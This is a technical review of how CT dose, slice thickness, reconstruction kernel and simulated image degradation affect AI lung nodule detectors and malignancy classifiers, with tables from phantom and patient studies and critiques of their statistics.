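Tsuchiya, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology*, tested much lower doses. They scanned solid and ground-glass nodules of 3, 5, 8 and 12 mm at 120 and 80 kV, with currents of 160, 80 and 10 mA. At their pitch of 0.8, these currents give 100, 50 and about 6 effective mAs. They reconstructed each scan in four ways and ran a commercial Fujifilm detector on 1 mm slices. The table gives the share of nodules found, excluding the 3 mm ground-glass nodules, which the product is not meant to detect. Hybrid and model-based reconstruction are both iterative, but model-based reconstruction takes much longer to compute.

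| Dose index | Filtered back projection | Hybrid iterative | Model-based iterative | Deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 mGy | 84.5% | 83.3% | 91.7% | 84.5% |
| 2.5 mGy | 82.1% | 85.7% | 89.3% | 83.3% |
| 1.2 mGy | 78.6% | 83.3% | 81.0% | 82.1% |
| 0.6 mGy | 73.8% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 83.3% |
| 0.3 mGy | 61.9% | 79.8% | 81.0% | 79.8% |
| 0.1 mGy | 0% | 71.4% | 72.6% | 75.0% |

Cutting the dose index from 5.1 to 0.3 mGy lowered performance by less than 5 percentage points with deep-learning reconstruction, but by more than 22 with filtered back projection. This difference is consistent with the image measurements. At 120 kV, reducing the current from 160 to 10 mA lowered the contrast-to-noise ratio of a large solid nodule from 11.8 to 2.7 with filtered back projection, close to the fourfold drop expected from the noise formula. With deep-learning reconstruction, the ratio fell only from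 47.0 to 26.7.

The 0% resulted instead from a failure to outline the lungs. The Fujifilm program draws this outline first and then searches inside it. In the noisiest images it failed to outline the lungs properly, so it missed even 12 mm solid nodules. On the same images, two radiologists who knew where the nodules were could still see 62.5% of the full set, including the smallest ones. A detectability index calculated for each nodule would not have predicted the program's failure, because the program failed before it began to look for nodules.

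### Why the studies disagree about dose

Much of the disagreement comes from the mix of nodules. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested four commercial detectors on 169 nodules in 60 arrangements. The dose index ranged from 0.15 to 5.7 mGy, nearly the same as in the Fujifilm experiment. The next table compares the two studies' rates at their highest and lowest doses. Chen and colleagues' rates are averages over two kernels and three reconstruction settings, while the Fujifilm rates are for deep-learning reconstruction.

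| Detector | Solid, high dose | Solid, lowest dose | Ground-glass, high dose | Ground-glass, lowest dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferRead CT Lung | 98% | 95% | 93% | 65% |
| uAI-ChestCare | 95% | 95% | 96% | 71% |
| LungDoc | 99% | 97% | 97% | 78% |
| Siemens Lung CAD | 79% | 85% | 46% | 52% |
| Fujifilm | 85% | 81% | 83% | 67% |

Four of the five detectors lost 16 to 28 percentage points on ground-glass nodules and at most 4 on solid ones, as the physics of contrast would suggest. A test set of mostly solid nodules could therefore show almost no effect of dose. The Bern experiment found no significant effect of density, and it is not clear why.

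In Chen and colleagues' study, the Siemens detector did slightly better at the lowest dose, while the other three did worse on the same scans. Two hospitals with identical scanners and protocols could therefore see opposite effects from a dose reduction if they used different software. The Siemens detector also missed about half of the ground-glass nodules at every dose.

The lowest dose in the experiment matters too, because detection can drop sharply between one dose and the next. In the study by Yao et al., the detector found 90 to 100% of the 5 mm nodules of −630 HU at about 0.3 mSv, but none of them at 0.1 mSv. A study whose lowest dose was 0.3 mSv would have reported no problem with these nodules. The detector missed the 5 mm nodules of −800 HU at all three doses, so they also showed no effect of dose.

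Reconstruction can offset some of the loss, especially by reducing false positives. Schwyzer, Messerli and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of dose reduction and iterative reconstruction algorithm*, ran InferRead on a phantom with 15 nodules at doses down to one-twentieth of the standard. A stronger setting of the same iterative method roughly halved the noise and cut the average number of false positives from 25 to 4. Sensitivity for ground-glass nodules still fell from 70% at the standard dose to 30% at the lower doses, a larger loss than Chen and colleagues measured for the same product. Each rate is based on only 20 observations, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

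Counting only missed nodules can hide such effects. *Analysis of Influencing Factors on Pulmonary Nodule Detection by Computed Tomography* (Liu, Zeng and Sun, 2024) found no significant difference in true positives between doses on a 64-row Toshiba scanner, but more false positives at low dose. Similarly, the detection rate of one of Wen and colleagues' three detectors barely changed, while its false positives rose from 3.9 per scan at 140 kV to 6.9 at 70 kV. The software may have misclassified noise as nodules.

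However, more noise does not always produce more false marks. The Fujifilm program made about three per scan at most doses, but only about one at the lowest dose, and none with filtered back projection. A hospital that tracked only false marks might therefore mistake its worst setting for a good one.

### Slice thickness

Liu and colleagues' detector found significantly more nodules on thin slices than on thick ones. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of a chest computed tomography protocol*, found the reverse at the thin end of the thickness range. They scanned nine ground-glass nodules of 6, 8 or 10 mm, all at −630 HU. They used General Electric's detector, Lung VCAR, to analyse every combination of three voltages, five currents, three slice thicknesses and four strengths of iterative reconstruction. Each row of the table averages over all the other settings.

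| Setting | Values tested | Nodules detected |
|---|---|---|
| Tube voltage | 80, 100, 120 kV | 14.8%, 9.8%, 6.7% |
| Tube current | 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 mA | 7.7%, 7.7%, 11.7%, 11.1%, 13.9% |
| Slice thickness | 0.625, 1.25, 2.5 mm | 0.4%, 14.4%, 16.5% |
| Iterative strength | 0%, 30%, 60%, 90% | 5.2%, 7.4%, 11.9%, 17.3% |

The 2.5 mm slices also gave the fewest false positives, 0.13 per scan compared with 0.97 for the thinnest slices. Even the smallest nodules, at 6 mm, were more than twice as thick as these slices, so the partial volume effect reduced contrast only slightly. The 2.5 mm slices therefore had the lower noise of thicker slices without their main drawback, but the results do not support using 5 mm slices.

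Noise, which Kang and colleagues suggested as the cause of the poor result with 0.625 mm slices, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With filtered back projection, halving the thickness from 1.25 mm raises noise by only 41%, yet detection fell almost to zero. Cutting the current from 400 to 25 mA should raise noise fourfold, but detection fell only by about half. The detector probably handled such thin slices poorly for some other reason, perhaps because its designers had worked with thicker ones.

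The best single combination was 80 kV, 200 mA, 1.25 mm slices and 90% iterative strength, which found six of the nine nodules with no false positives. With 180 combinations and only nine nodules, chance probably influenced which one ranked first. The better results at lower voltage are also puzzling because the dose was lower too, and the researchers could not explain them. They conflict with *Optimal Dose Levels in Screening Chest CT for Unimpaired Detection* (Christe, Szucs-Farkas and colleagues, 2013), an earlier experiment with radiologists and detection software. In that experiment, sensitivity for ground-glass nodules was significantly worse at 80 kV whatever the current, and the researchers recommended 100 kV and 25 mAs.

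### Pitch

None of these studies reports comparing different pitches. Tsuchiya and colleagues kept pitch at 0.8, Yao and colleagues at 0.992 and Chen and colleagues at 1.2, while Kang and colleagues did not report it. The tube-current results indicate what a higher pitch might do on a scanner that does not raise the current to compensate, but they can't show whether spiral artefacts near the ribs affect detection. A researcher could test this by scanning one phantom at several pitches while holding the effective mAs constant, although a motionless phantom would not show the benefit of a shorter breath-hold.

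### Measurement, type and follow-up category

Lower doses had little effect on the measured diameters of solid nodules. At about 0.1 mSv, the average deviation in the study by Yao et al. was 1.9% at 100 kV and 3.8% at 70 kV, or 0.15 to 0.3 mm for an 8 mm nodule. The average change between kernels in Soliman's study was similar, and it moved a few nodules across a threshold. The deviation was larger for ground-glass nodules, at 7 to 9%, but Lung-RADS recommends yearly follow-up for an 8 mm nonsolid nodule anyway.

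Chen and colleagues also tested classification by comparing each nodule's assigned Lung-RADS category with the correct one. The three fully automatic products, InferRead, uAI-ChestCare and LungDoc, assigned the correct category to 55%, 57% and 69% of nodules, respectively. The Siemens product does not assign nodule types, so people worked out the category from its measurements and were right 81% of the time.

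Most of these errors were already present at the standard dose. As the dose fell to its lowest level, overall accuracy rose from 55% to 59% for InferRead, fell from 61% to 52% for uAI-ChestCare and stayed at about 70% for LungDoc. But LungDoc's accuracy rose from 81% to 94% for category 2, which leads to yearly follow-up, and fell from 50% to 29% for the very suspicious category 4B.

Nodule type was the main source of error. The automatic products often labelled solid nodules as calcified, the same mistake that the Tianjin software made with a sharp kernel. They also labelled some ground-glass nodules as part-solid, an error that can move a nodule to a higher-risk category. Chen and colleagues attributed this error to noise. The researchers point out that smooth spheres may make classification easier than it is in patients. But a uniform sphere of 100 HU might look more like a calcified nodule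 than a real solid tumour does, so the error rates could be too low or too high. The Bern group later switched from phantoms to patient scans to study how dose affects malignancy scores.

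## Patient scans made noisier or thicker by computer

Scanning a patient again at several lower doses would expose them to radiation for no medical benefit, so researchers often take one ordinary scan and degrade it by computer to simulate the lower doses. Every version shows the same nodules in the same places in a real patient's lungs. However, a classifier's output may change because of a flaw in the simulation rather than because of the lower dose.

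In *Influence of CT dose reduction on AI-driven malignancy estimation*, Peters, Solomon and colleagues (2023) used this approach to test a commercial malignancy classifier. Soliman used it in two studies of a nodule detector. The results of all three studies depend on how the computer simulates a lower dose or a thicker slice.

### Simulating a lower dose

The most faithful method adds noise to the scanner's raw measurements and then reconstructs the images again. If a measurement at the original dose counted N X-rays, its relative variance (the square of its relative error) is 1/N. At a fraction a of the dose, the variance would be 1/(aN). The data already contain the original noise, so the program has to add only the difference:

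added variance = (1 − a)/a × 1/N

To simulate 25% of the original dose, the program adds noise with three times the original variance, which doubles the total noise. To simulate 5%, it adds noise with 19 times the original variance, which raises the total noise about 4.5-fold.

Noise from the detector's electronics matters most where few X-rays get through. A formula in Liu, Corino and colleagues (2026), *A Comparative Analysis of CT Degradation for LDCT Nodule Classification using Radiomics*, accounts for this by multiplying the added variance by

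1 + (1 + a)/a × E/N

where E is the variance of the electronic noise. Take an invented scanner with E = 100 and a simulated dose of 5%. For a ray that delivered 10,000 X-rays through the lungs at the original dose, the correction is 1.21. For a ray that delivered only 1,000 across the shoulders, it is 3.1. Real low-dose scans are therefore much noisier in some places than in others, and often have streaks at the level of the shoulders. *Noise simulation in x-ray CT* (2005) describes how to obtain the values for such a model from phantom measurements on each scanner.

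Few researchers can access raw measurements, so most studies start from the finished images. The simplest method adds an independent random number to every pixel, as Soliman did in *Beyond Benchmarks*. Real CT noise is coarser because reconstruction correlates the noise in neighbouring pixels, and the noise also varies across the body. A neural network can average away much of the independent noise, so this method may make a detector look more robust than it is.

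Peters and colleagues used a more careful tool, which Alsaihati, Solomon and Samei (2022) describe in *Development and validation of a generic image-based noise addition software*. It measures the noise texture of the original images and estimates the raw measurements behind them. It then adds random noise to these estimates in proportion to their values and projects that noise back into the image. Finally, it filters the noise to match the original texture and scales it to the chosen dose. In 74 patients with real scans at both high and low doses, the simulated noise differed in strength from the real noise by 2.4%.

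The Bern researchers measured noise in the back muscle of ten patients for *Impact of Simulated Reduced-Dose Chest CT on Diagnosing Pulmonary T1 Tumors* (Peters, Munz and colleagues, 2024). Noise rose from 22.4 HU at full dose to 39.9 HU at a simulated 25% dose and 86.0 HU at 5%. The square-root rule predicts 45 and 100 HU. The shortfall is probably harmless, because all the measurements fit a combination of noise that follows the rule, starting from 19 HU at full dose, and 12 HU of variation that does not depend on dose. The natural texture of muscle could account for that variation.

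Iterative reconstruction, which produced 71 of the 169 scans in the 2023 study, poses a harder problem. In a real low-dose scan, the algorithm might smooth away a faint nodule along with the noise, whereas the simulation adds noise to an image in which the nodule is intact. Alsaihati and colleagues included iterative methods in their check, but they compared noise strength numerically and texture by eye, and neither comparison would reveal a missing nodule.

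Noise that looks convincing to a person may still be wrong. Liu and colleagues, a team in Milan, tried three ways of making standard-dose scans resemble low-dose ones:

- adding noise to raw data recalculated from the images
- Pix2Pix, a neural network that learned to imitate the raw-data method from 50 pairs of chest scans
- CycleGAN, a network that learned the general look of low-dose scans from unpaired examples

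They then measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is 0 if the statistics match. The distance between the unaltered standard-dose images and real low-dose scans was 1.15. Adding noise increased it to 4.07 and Pix2Pix to 4.67, while CycleGAN reduced it to 0.17.

The comparison favored CycleGAN, because it learned from the same low-dose scans and the researchers used this distance to choose its final version. The real low-dose scans also came from different patients, so the distance reflects differences between patients as well as in dose. Still, a classifier that fails on images made with either of the other methods may be failing because of something that real low-dose scans do not contain.

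The absolute dose behind a label such as "25% dose" depends on the original scan. *LoDoPaB-CT, a benchmark dataset for low-dose computed tomography reconstruction* reports tube currents from 40 to 627 mA in LIDC-IDRI, so "25% dose" could mean the equivalent of anything from 10 to 157 mA. The chest-only scans in the 2023 Bern study had an average dose index of 13.4 mGy, so 25% corresponds to about 3.4 mGy, slightly above the AAPM's screening limit, and 5% to about 0.7 mGy.

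### Simulating thicker slices

A program can imitate a thick slice by averaging neighbouring thin ones. With filtered back projection, the average of four adjacent 1.25 mm slices is almost the same as one 5 mm slice, including its lower noise and partial volume effect. This makes simulated thickness easier to trust than simulated dose, although averaging can't reproduce a thick slice computed directly by an iterative method.

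The main limit on making scans thicker by computer is the thickness of the original slices. *Deep convolutional neural networks for multiplanar lung nodule detection* reports a range of 0.6 to 5.0 mm in LIDC-IDRI, where many scans have 2.5 mm slices. Averaging two 2.5 mm slices gives a 5 mm slice, but no whole number of them gives 3 mm. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, the images labelled 3 mm had a spacing of 2.5 mm. If a classifier gives similar results on "thin" and "3 mm" images, it may therefore be only because the images hardly differed.

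### A malignancy score at 25% and 5% of the dose

The classifier in the 2023 Bern study is a neural network trained on NLST scans. A radiologist marks a nodule, and the software outlines it and returns a score from 1 to 10. A score of 4 or less corresponds to a malignancy risk below 5%, and a score of 9 or 10 to a risk above 65%.

Peters and colleagues ran the software on 196 nodules in 169 patients. Biopsy or surgery had confirmed that every nodule was malignant. The scans came from more than 20 sites and five scanner manufacturers. The researchers counted a score as correct if it was 9 or 10 under the "rule-in" approach, or above 4 under the "rule-out" approach.

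| | Full dose | 25% dose | 5% dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 8.5 | 8.4 | 8.2 |
| Agreement with full-dose scores (kappa) | – | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Correct under rule-in | 58.2% | 56.1% | 52.0% |
| Correct under rule-out | 95.9% | 96.4% | 94.4% |
| Nodules moved to a lower risk group | – | 8 | 22 |
| Nodules moved to a higher risk group | – | 5 | 7 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. In its basic form, it counts a change from 10 to 9 the same as a change from 10 to 3, so the fall to 0.54 could reflect mostly one-point changes. Changes in risk group are more informative. At 25% of the dose, 13 nodules (7%) changed group, and at 5%, 29 (15%) did, most of them moving down. These changes are hard to see in the mean score, which fell by only 0.3 points.

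The rule-in result was significantly worse at 5% dose than at full dose, while the small change at 25% could easily be chance. Most of the failures occurred even without simulated noise. The software scored 82 of the 196 cancers below 9 at full dose, and the 5% simulation added a net 12. One 65-year-old former smoker had a 10 mm small-cell cancer that the software rated low-risk at all three doses, with scores of 4, 3 and 3.

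The rule-out result barely changed with dose. The software scored 8 cancers at 4 or below at full dose, 7 at 25% dose and 11 at 5%. This is partly because the cancers were large. Of the 196 nodules, 85 were solid and more than 15 mm across, and only 16 were solid and 8 mm or smaller. Most scores were far above 4, so noise was unlikely to push them that low. Small cancers with scores of 5 or 6 would be a harder test.

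The study also left out 41 patients, about one in five of those with simulated scans, because the software could not process their scans. For example, the slices were too thick or the software could not outline the nodule. A hospital would have to count these patients as cases without a result.

### What a cohort without benign nodules leaves out

Specificity and AUC are undefined in a cohort with no benign nodules, because specificity is the share of benign nodules that the software leaves below the threshold, and AUC compares malignant nodules with benign ones. The failure rate in such a cohort is 1 minus sensitivity, which under the rule-in approach is 41.8% at full dose and 48.0% at 5% dose.

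The missing results for benign nodules matter because noise could affect their scores in more than one way. If noise lowers every score, benign nodules will look safer and specificity will rise. If it instead pulls all scores toward the middle, low scores will rise, and some patients with harmless nodules will need extra tests. Either pattern could produce the downward shift that Peters and colleagues saw in cancers.

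In ordinary practice, the overall failure rate would depend mainly on the effect on benign nodules. If 5% of nodules are malignant, a fall in sensitivity from 58.2% to 52.0% adds only 0.3 percentage points to that rate, while a one-point fall in specificity adds 0.95. The lack of benign nodules also limits the rule-out result. A program that gave every nodule a score of 10 would be right about all 196 cancers at every dose but could never rule cancer out. Peters and colleagues chose the cohort to measure how many cancers the software would miss, and they call for a repeat with benign nodules.

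Radiologists' assessments of scans from the same archive also differed between doses. In the 2024 study, two radiologists recorded the size and type of 250 tumours at each dose, and Peters and colleagues converted their answers to Lung-RADS categories. For one radiologist, 15% of the tumours changed category between full dose and 25% dose, and 17% between full dose and 5% dose. For the other, the figures were 18% and 20%. Some tumours moved to a higher category and others to a lower one.

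The rates hardly rose when the dose fell by another four-fifths, so much of the change probably came from reading the same tumour twice. The classifier's changes doubled between the two doses, which more clearly suggests an effect of noise. The comparison is rough because Lung-RADS categories and the software's three risk groups have different boundaries.

### Training at one dose, testing at another

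Training a classifier on noisy images might make it more reliable on noisy scans. Liu and colleagues tested this with radiomics classifiers that separate nodules rated as probably malignant from the rest, using radiologists' ratings rather than biopsy results as labels. They trained the classifiers on standard-dose scans from 695 LIDC-IDRI patients, with and without simulated degradation, and tested them on real low-dose scans from the same collection.

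| Training images | AUC, validation | AUC, test | Sensitivity, test | Specificity, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, untouched | 0.863 | 0.789 | 57% | 92% |
| Added noise | 0.844 | 0.844 | 66% | 88% |
| Pix2Pix | 0.843 | 0.859 | 68% | 89% |
| CycleGAN | 0.854 | 0.861 | 74% | 86% |

Liu and colleagues' validation results cast doubt on their conclusion that a classifier trained on untouched standard-dose scans fails on low-dose ones. The validation scans were also real low-dose scans, from the other half of the same 315 patients, and the classifier trained on untouched images had the highest AUC of the four on them. A difference in dose can't explain why it did well on one half and badly on the other.

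Chance is a better explanation. The low-dose patients had only 69 nodules rated malignant, about 35 of them in the test half, so the gap in sensitivity between 57% and 74% amounts to about six nodules. CycleGAN had also been trained on the images of all 315 low-dose patients, including those in the test half, though not on their malignancy ratings.

Ahmadyar, Kamali-Asl and colleagues (2025) report a much larger effect in *Automated pulmonary nodule classification from low-dose CT images using ERBNet*. Their three-dimensional networks decide whether a small cube of the scan contains a nodule or something else, such as a vessel, which is the final step in many nodule detectors. Despite the paper's title, the networks do not judge malignancy or type. The researchers simulated four lower doses from LUNA16 scans and trained a separate network at each dose. The test set had 400 nodules and 400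 non-nodules, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Simulated dose | Accuracy, network trained at that dose | Accuracy, network trained at full dose |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| 20% | 91.1% | 60.0% |
| 40% | 92.7% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

For networks trained and tested at the same dose, accuracy fell gradually as the dose was reduced, as expected from the physics. For the network trained at full dose, accuracy fell from 97% to 63% at the first dose reduction and then hardly changed. Cutting the dose to 60% should raise noise by only 29%, while cutting it to 10% should more than triple it. If noise were the cause, accuracy at these two doses should differ far more than it did.

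The simulation is a more likely cause. Ahmadyar and colleagues calculated artificial raw data from the finished images, added noise and reconstructed new images, whereas the full-dose images never went through these steps. Any change in sharpness or brightness along the way would therefore appear in all the simulated images, whatever their dose. The reverse test supports this explanation, since the network trained at 10% dose reached only 57.5% on full-dose images, which had less noise than its training images. Processing the full-dose images in the same way without adding noise would show how much of the drop in performance is an artefact of the simulation.

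The program also adds all the noise expected at the lower dose, as if the original image had none. If its assumed X-ray count matched the original scan's, the noise at 60% dose would rise by 63% instead of the correct 29%. This error shrinks at lower doses, where the added noise is much larger than the original noise.

An ensemble that combined all five networks reached 95.0% accuracy on a mixture of doses. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers tried 20,000 random weightings of the networks and kept the one that did best on test data. The paper reports a specificity of 86.0%, but its other results imply about 94%. Accuracy was 85.8% on 60 nodules and 60 non-nodules from a hospital in Tehran, again with simulated doses. That is a better guide to performance elsewhere, though the sample is small. All these figures measure how well the networks separate nodules from non-nodules,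 not cancers from benign nodules.

### Thick slices and missed nodules

Soliman's two studies tested the same nodule detector, a freely available network trained on LUNA16, on degraded scans from LIDC-IDRI. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from March 2026, covered 21 scans. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, from May, covered 154. The table gives the share of nodules the detector found.

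| | March: 126 nodules | May: 408 nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 45.2% | 84.8% |
| Noise for 50% dose | 42.1% | – |
| Noise for 25% dose | 41.3% | – |
| 3 mm slices | 41.3% | 82.4% |
| 5 mm slices | 26.2% | 71.6% |

In both studies, the detector missed many more nodules with 5 mm slices, but 3 mm slices made little difference. With added noise, it missed only four or five more of the 126 nodules. This does not show that dose is unimportant, because the noise was simple and independent, and *Beyond Benchmarks* gives its strength only in relative terms. Soliman acknowledges in the later kernel study that its simulated changes are not calibrated to real scanners.

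The March baseline of 45.2% is surprisingly low. The dataset was not external, although *Beyond Benchmarks* attributes the low baseline to the difficulty of working on an external one. All 888 LUNA16 scans come from LIDC-IDRI, as Setio, Traverso and colleagues explain in *Validation, comparison, and combination of algorithms for automatic detection of pulmonary nodules* (2016). Most of the 21 scans were probably in the detector's training data, which should have made the nodules easier to detect. Hugging Face's *lung nodule ct detection*, the page that distributes the detector, reports that it found essentially every nodule in its own validation set. That figure may include low-confidence marks, which Soliman discarded, but a gap this large needs further explanation.

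The rule for counting a hit was lenient, so it can't be the reason. Soliman accepted any mark within 15 mm of a nodule's centre and described this as the LUNA16 convention, but LUNA16 requires the mark to lie within the nodule's radius, which is 3 mm for a nodule 6 mm across.

The list of nodules is a more likely cause. LUNA16 has 1.3 nodules per scan, while the March study has 6, although both should include only nodules that at least three of four radiologists agreed on. Setio and colleagues left out 11,509 marks for nodules smaller than 3 mm and 19,004 for other abnormalities. If the March list included some of these, the study counted the detector as wrong for missing things it wasn't trained to find.

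Results from the May study suggest that this happened. The study tested 408 nodules at three slice settings, giving 1,224 results, but its analysis by nodule size includes only 924. The missing 300 results correspond to 100 nodules, and the size analysis excluded nodules with no measurable diameter. Ahmadyar and colleagues note that LIDC-IDRI records nodules under 3 mm as single points, which have no diameter, so about a quarter of the May study's nodules were probably smaller than 3 mm. The published counts imply that the detector found about 60% of these and 86% of the rest.

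Small nodules explain only part of the March study's low detection rate. Under that study's three-radiologist rule, the same detector found 78.2% of nodules in the 154 scans. It found none of the 12 nodules in two of the March scans, but excluding those two raises the March rate only to 50%. In one of them, the detector's high-confidence marks did not match the locations the radiologists marked, which could mean that the coordinates were misaligned. Unless the 21 March scans were very unusual, something in the processing probably changed between the studies.

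The May figures are therefore a better guide to the size of the slice effect. With 5 mm slices, the detector lost 54 of the 346 nodules it had found on the original images, a relative drop of 16%, compared with 42% in March. Neither study reports false positives, so we can't tell from them whether thick slices also reduced the number of false marks.

### Nodule size and position between slices

In the May study, Soliman divided the reconstruction interval by each nodule's diameter. The detector found 92.4% of nodules when the interval was less than half the diameter, 78.0% when it was between half and the full diameter, and 61.4% when it was at least the full diameter.

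This pattern fits the partial volume effect, but it also occurs because small nodules are harder to find on any images. The last group includes a 4 mm nodule at a 5 mm interval but never a 20 mm nodule. The pooled percentages can't separate the effect of the interval from that of nodule size, but comparing the same small nodules at 1 mm and 5 mm intervals would do so.

The study's more novel claim is that two identical nodules may have different chances of detection because one happens to lie at the centre of a slice and the other between two slices. Soliman expressed this position as a number from 0, at the centre of a slice, to 0.5, at the boundary with the next, and sorted the nodules into five groups. With 5 mm slices, the detector found 65.9% of nodules in the group nearest the centre, 79.5% in the middle group and 61.9% in the group nearest the boundary.

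According to the study, the 95% confidence intervals of the middle group and the two outer groups do not overlap. The printed intervals do:

| Position | Nodules found | Printed 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Near the centre of a slice | 58 of 88 | 55.7–76.1% |
| Between centre and boundary | 58 of 73 | 69.9–87.7% |
| Near the boundary between slices | 39 of 63 | 54.4–71.9% |

The last interval is also too narrow for 63 nodules. A standard calculation gives about 50% to 73%. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, but the results at 1 mm suggest that chance could have produced the 17.6-percentage-point spread at 5 mm. Position should hardly matter at 1 mm, yet sensitivity ranged from 78.5% to 98.5% between groups. The study treats that larger spread of 20 points as noise.

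The detector also did worse on nodules at the centre of a slice than on those in the middle group, although central nodules keep the most contrast and should be found most often. Soliman suggests several possible causes, including errors in locating the slices. The study also matched nodules to detection results by their order in two lists, which could have assigned some nodules the wrong position. The physical argument for an effect of position is sound, particularly for nodules smaller than the interval, but these data do not establish how large the effect is.

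Soliman also describes nodules of 3 to 6 mm as the Lung-RADS category 3 range, in which a missed nodule means no follow-up recommendation, but this is mostly wrong. At a first screening scan, category 3 starts at 6 mm for solid nodules. Patients with smaller solid nodules return after a year, as do patients with no nodules, so missing a smaller nodule does not change the date of the next scan. The description is partly right for later screening rounds, where a new solid nodule of 4 mm to just under 6 mm is in category 3 and calls for a scan after 6 months.

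The risk is mainly in routine chest scans, because screening protocols shouldn't produce 5 mm slices. At a 5 mm interval, a solid nodule of 6 to 8 mm falls into the group in which the detector found 78.0% of nodules. A nodule of that size is large enough to need a repeat scan under the Fleischner guidelines.

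## The same patients scanned or reconstructed in different ways

Researchers can also get two versions of one patient's images without simulating them, by reconstructing one scan twice or scanning the patient twice. Because the patient is the same, any change in the software's output must come from the images.

Reconstructing one scan twice gives a cleaner comparison than scanning the patient twice, because both sets of images come from the same breath-hold and the same X-ray exposure. It also adds no radiation. But it can only test reconstruction settings such as kernel and slice thickness. Testing tube current, voltage or pitch requires a second scan.

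A classifier's output would vary a little between two scans of the same patient even if the settings were identical, because the patient takes a new breath, the nodule lands in a different place relative to the slices, and the noise is different. *Assessing Agreement between Radiomic Features Computed for Multiple CT Imaging Settings* (2016) used a dataset of 32 lung cancer patients, each scanned twice within 15 minutes. Each scan was reconstructed with 1.25, 2.5 and 5 mm slices and two kernels. Comparing images reconstructed the same way from the two scans shows the ordinary variation, while comparing images reconstructed differently from one scan shows the effect of reconstruction.

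Paired results also need a paired count. Suppose a detector finds 160 of 200 nodules at one setting and 150 at another. It may have lost 10 nodules and gained none, or lost 30 and gained 20. Sensitivity falls by 5 percentage points either way, but in the second case the result changes for five times as many nodules. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the nodules whose result changed:

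χ² = (lost − gained)² ÷ (lost + gained)

This gives 10 in the first case, which would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.002), and 2 in the second, which easily could (p = 0.16).

### Nodule type in 300 screening scans

Mao and colleagues compared four versions of each Tianjin scan, including two with 2 mm slices. The table shows how often the AVIEW software agreed with the two radiologists, who found a relevant nodule in 111 of the 300 scans.

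| | Medium-soft, 1 mm | Sharp, 1 mm | Medium-soft, 2 mm | Soft, 2 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per scan | 77.5% | 31.5% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Specificity per scan | 87.3% | 91.0% | 85.2% | 85.7% |
| Radiologists' nodule found | 97 of 111 | 91 of 111 | 93 of 111 | 94 of 111 |
| Agreement on nodule type | 50 of 57 (88%) | 11 of 62 (18%) | 43 of 55 (78%) | 32 of 53 (60%) |
| Solid nodules typed as calcified | 0 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
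| Solid nodules typed as nonsolid | 2 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

The kernel had a large effect on the nodule type the software assigned. Slice thickness had a smaller effect, and the drop in agreement from 88% to 78% could be chance (p = 0.18). The errors did go in the direction the partial volume effect predicts, as the number of solid nodules typed as nonsolid rose from two on thinner slices to eight at 2 mm. The soft kernel doubled that number. For the 69-year-old woman whose nodule the software typed in three ways, the kernel seems to have mattered more than the thickness, because the software still typed her nodule as solid on 2 mm images with the medium-soft kernel.

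AVIEW made those 2 mm images from the 1 mm images rather than by a true second reconstruction, although Mao and colleagues expect the difference to be minimal. The study tested no slices thicker than 2 mm.

The comparison of nodule types is also less closely paired than the rest of the study. It includes a nodule only if it was both the radiologists' most important nodule and the largest one the software found. Which nodule the software identified as largest varied between versions, so the four columns describe overlapping but different groups. Each group has only five part-solid nodules, of which the software classified one, none, two and two correctly. It performed poorly at every setting, but five nodules are too few to show whether the settings affect accuracy for part-solid nodules, the type most likely to be cancer.

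The radiologists judged nodule type on images reconstructed with the medium-soft kernel, which may have favoured the software's results with that kernel. This could explain some disagreements over faint nodules, but it is unlikely to explain why the software labelled 46 of 57 solid nodules as calcified with the sharp kernel.

Mao and colleagues conclude that the kernel did not significantly affect whether the software found the radiologists' nodule (p = 0.26). The paper names McNemar's test, which is paired, but all three of its p-values for finding the nodule match a test that treats the versions as scans of different patients. A paired test might give a different result. The software found 97 nodules with the other kernel and 91 with the sharp one. If it lost six nodules with the sharp kernel and gained none, an exact McNemar's test would give p = 0.03. If it lost 13 and gained 7, p would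 be 0.26. The kernel's effect on finding nodules is still far smaller than its effect on classifying them by type, and Mao and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one of 36 screening participants and one of phantoms, that also found no significant effect on detection.

Comparing the same patients across settings also reveals failures that the settings did not cause. AVIEW missed one lesion of 39,810 mm³, equivalent to a sphere about 42 mm across, in all four versions of the scan because the software excludes anything above 30,000 mm³, regardless of kernel or slice thickness.

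Mao and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment that tested a detector on thin and thick slices from only ten patients. Sensitivity was 95.2% with thin slices and 94.2% with thick ones, but fell to 88.6% when the thick slices were also further apart. Overlapping the thick slices seems to have prevented most of the loss, as the physics would suggest.

Using 3 mm slices has a larger effect on children's scans. Health Imaging's *AI primed for pulmonary nodule detection in adults, falls short* reports that a detector developed for adults found 39% of nodules on 1 mm slices and 26% on 3 mm slices. The share of its marks that were real nodules also fell, from 62% to 48%. The detector did better when the researchers excluded the smallest nodules, so a hospital that sees mainly adults with larger nodules might see a smaller drop in performance on 3 mm slices.

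### Risk scores from one scan

*Exploring the impact of acquisition and reconstruction parameters* reports a test of Sybil, which rates a person's risk rather than a nodule's. Each scan was reconstructed in six versions, using a smooth, medium or sharp kernel with 1 mm or 2 mm slices. The predicted risks varied between versions, although both thicknesses are acceptable for screening. To judge how much this matters, a clinic would also need to know how many people the variation moved across its threshold for further tests.

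Simon and colleagues asked whether such changes make Sybil worse at ranking patients. They compared 2 mm with 5 mm slices. They also compared kernels, using pairs of image sets with the same voltage, exposure, reconstruction interval and field of view.

| Kernels compared | Pairs | One-year AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and bone | 1,049 | 0.84 and 0.86 |
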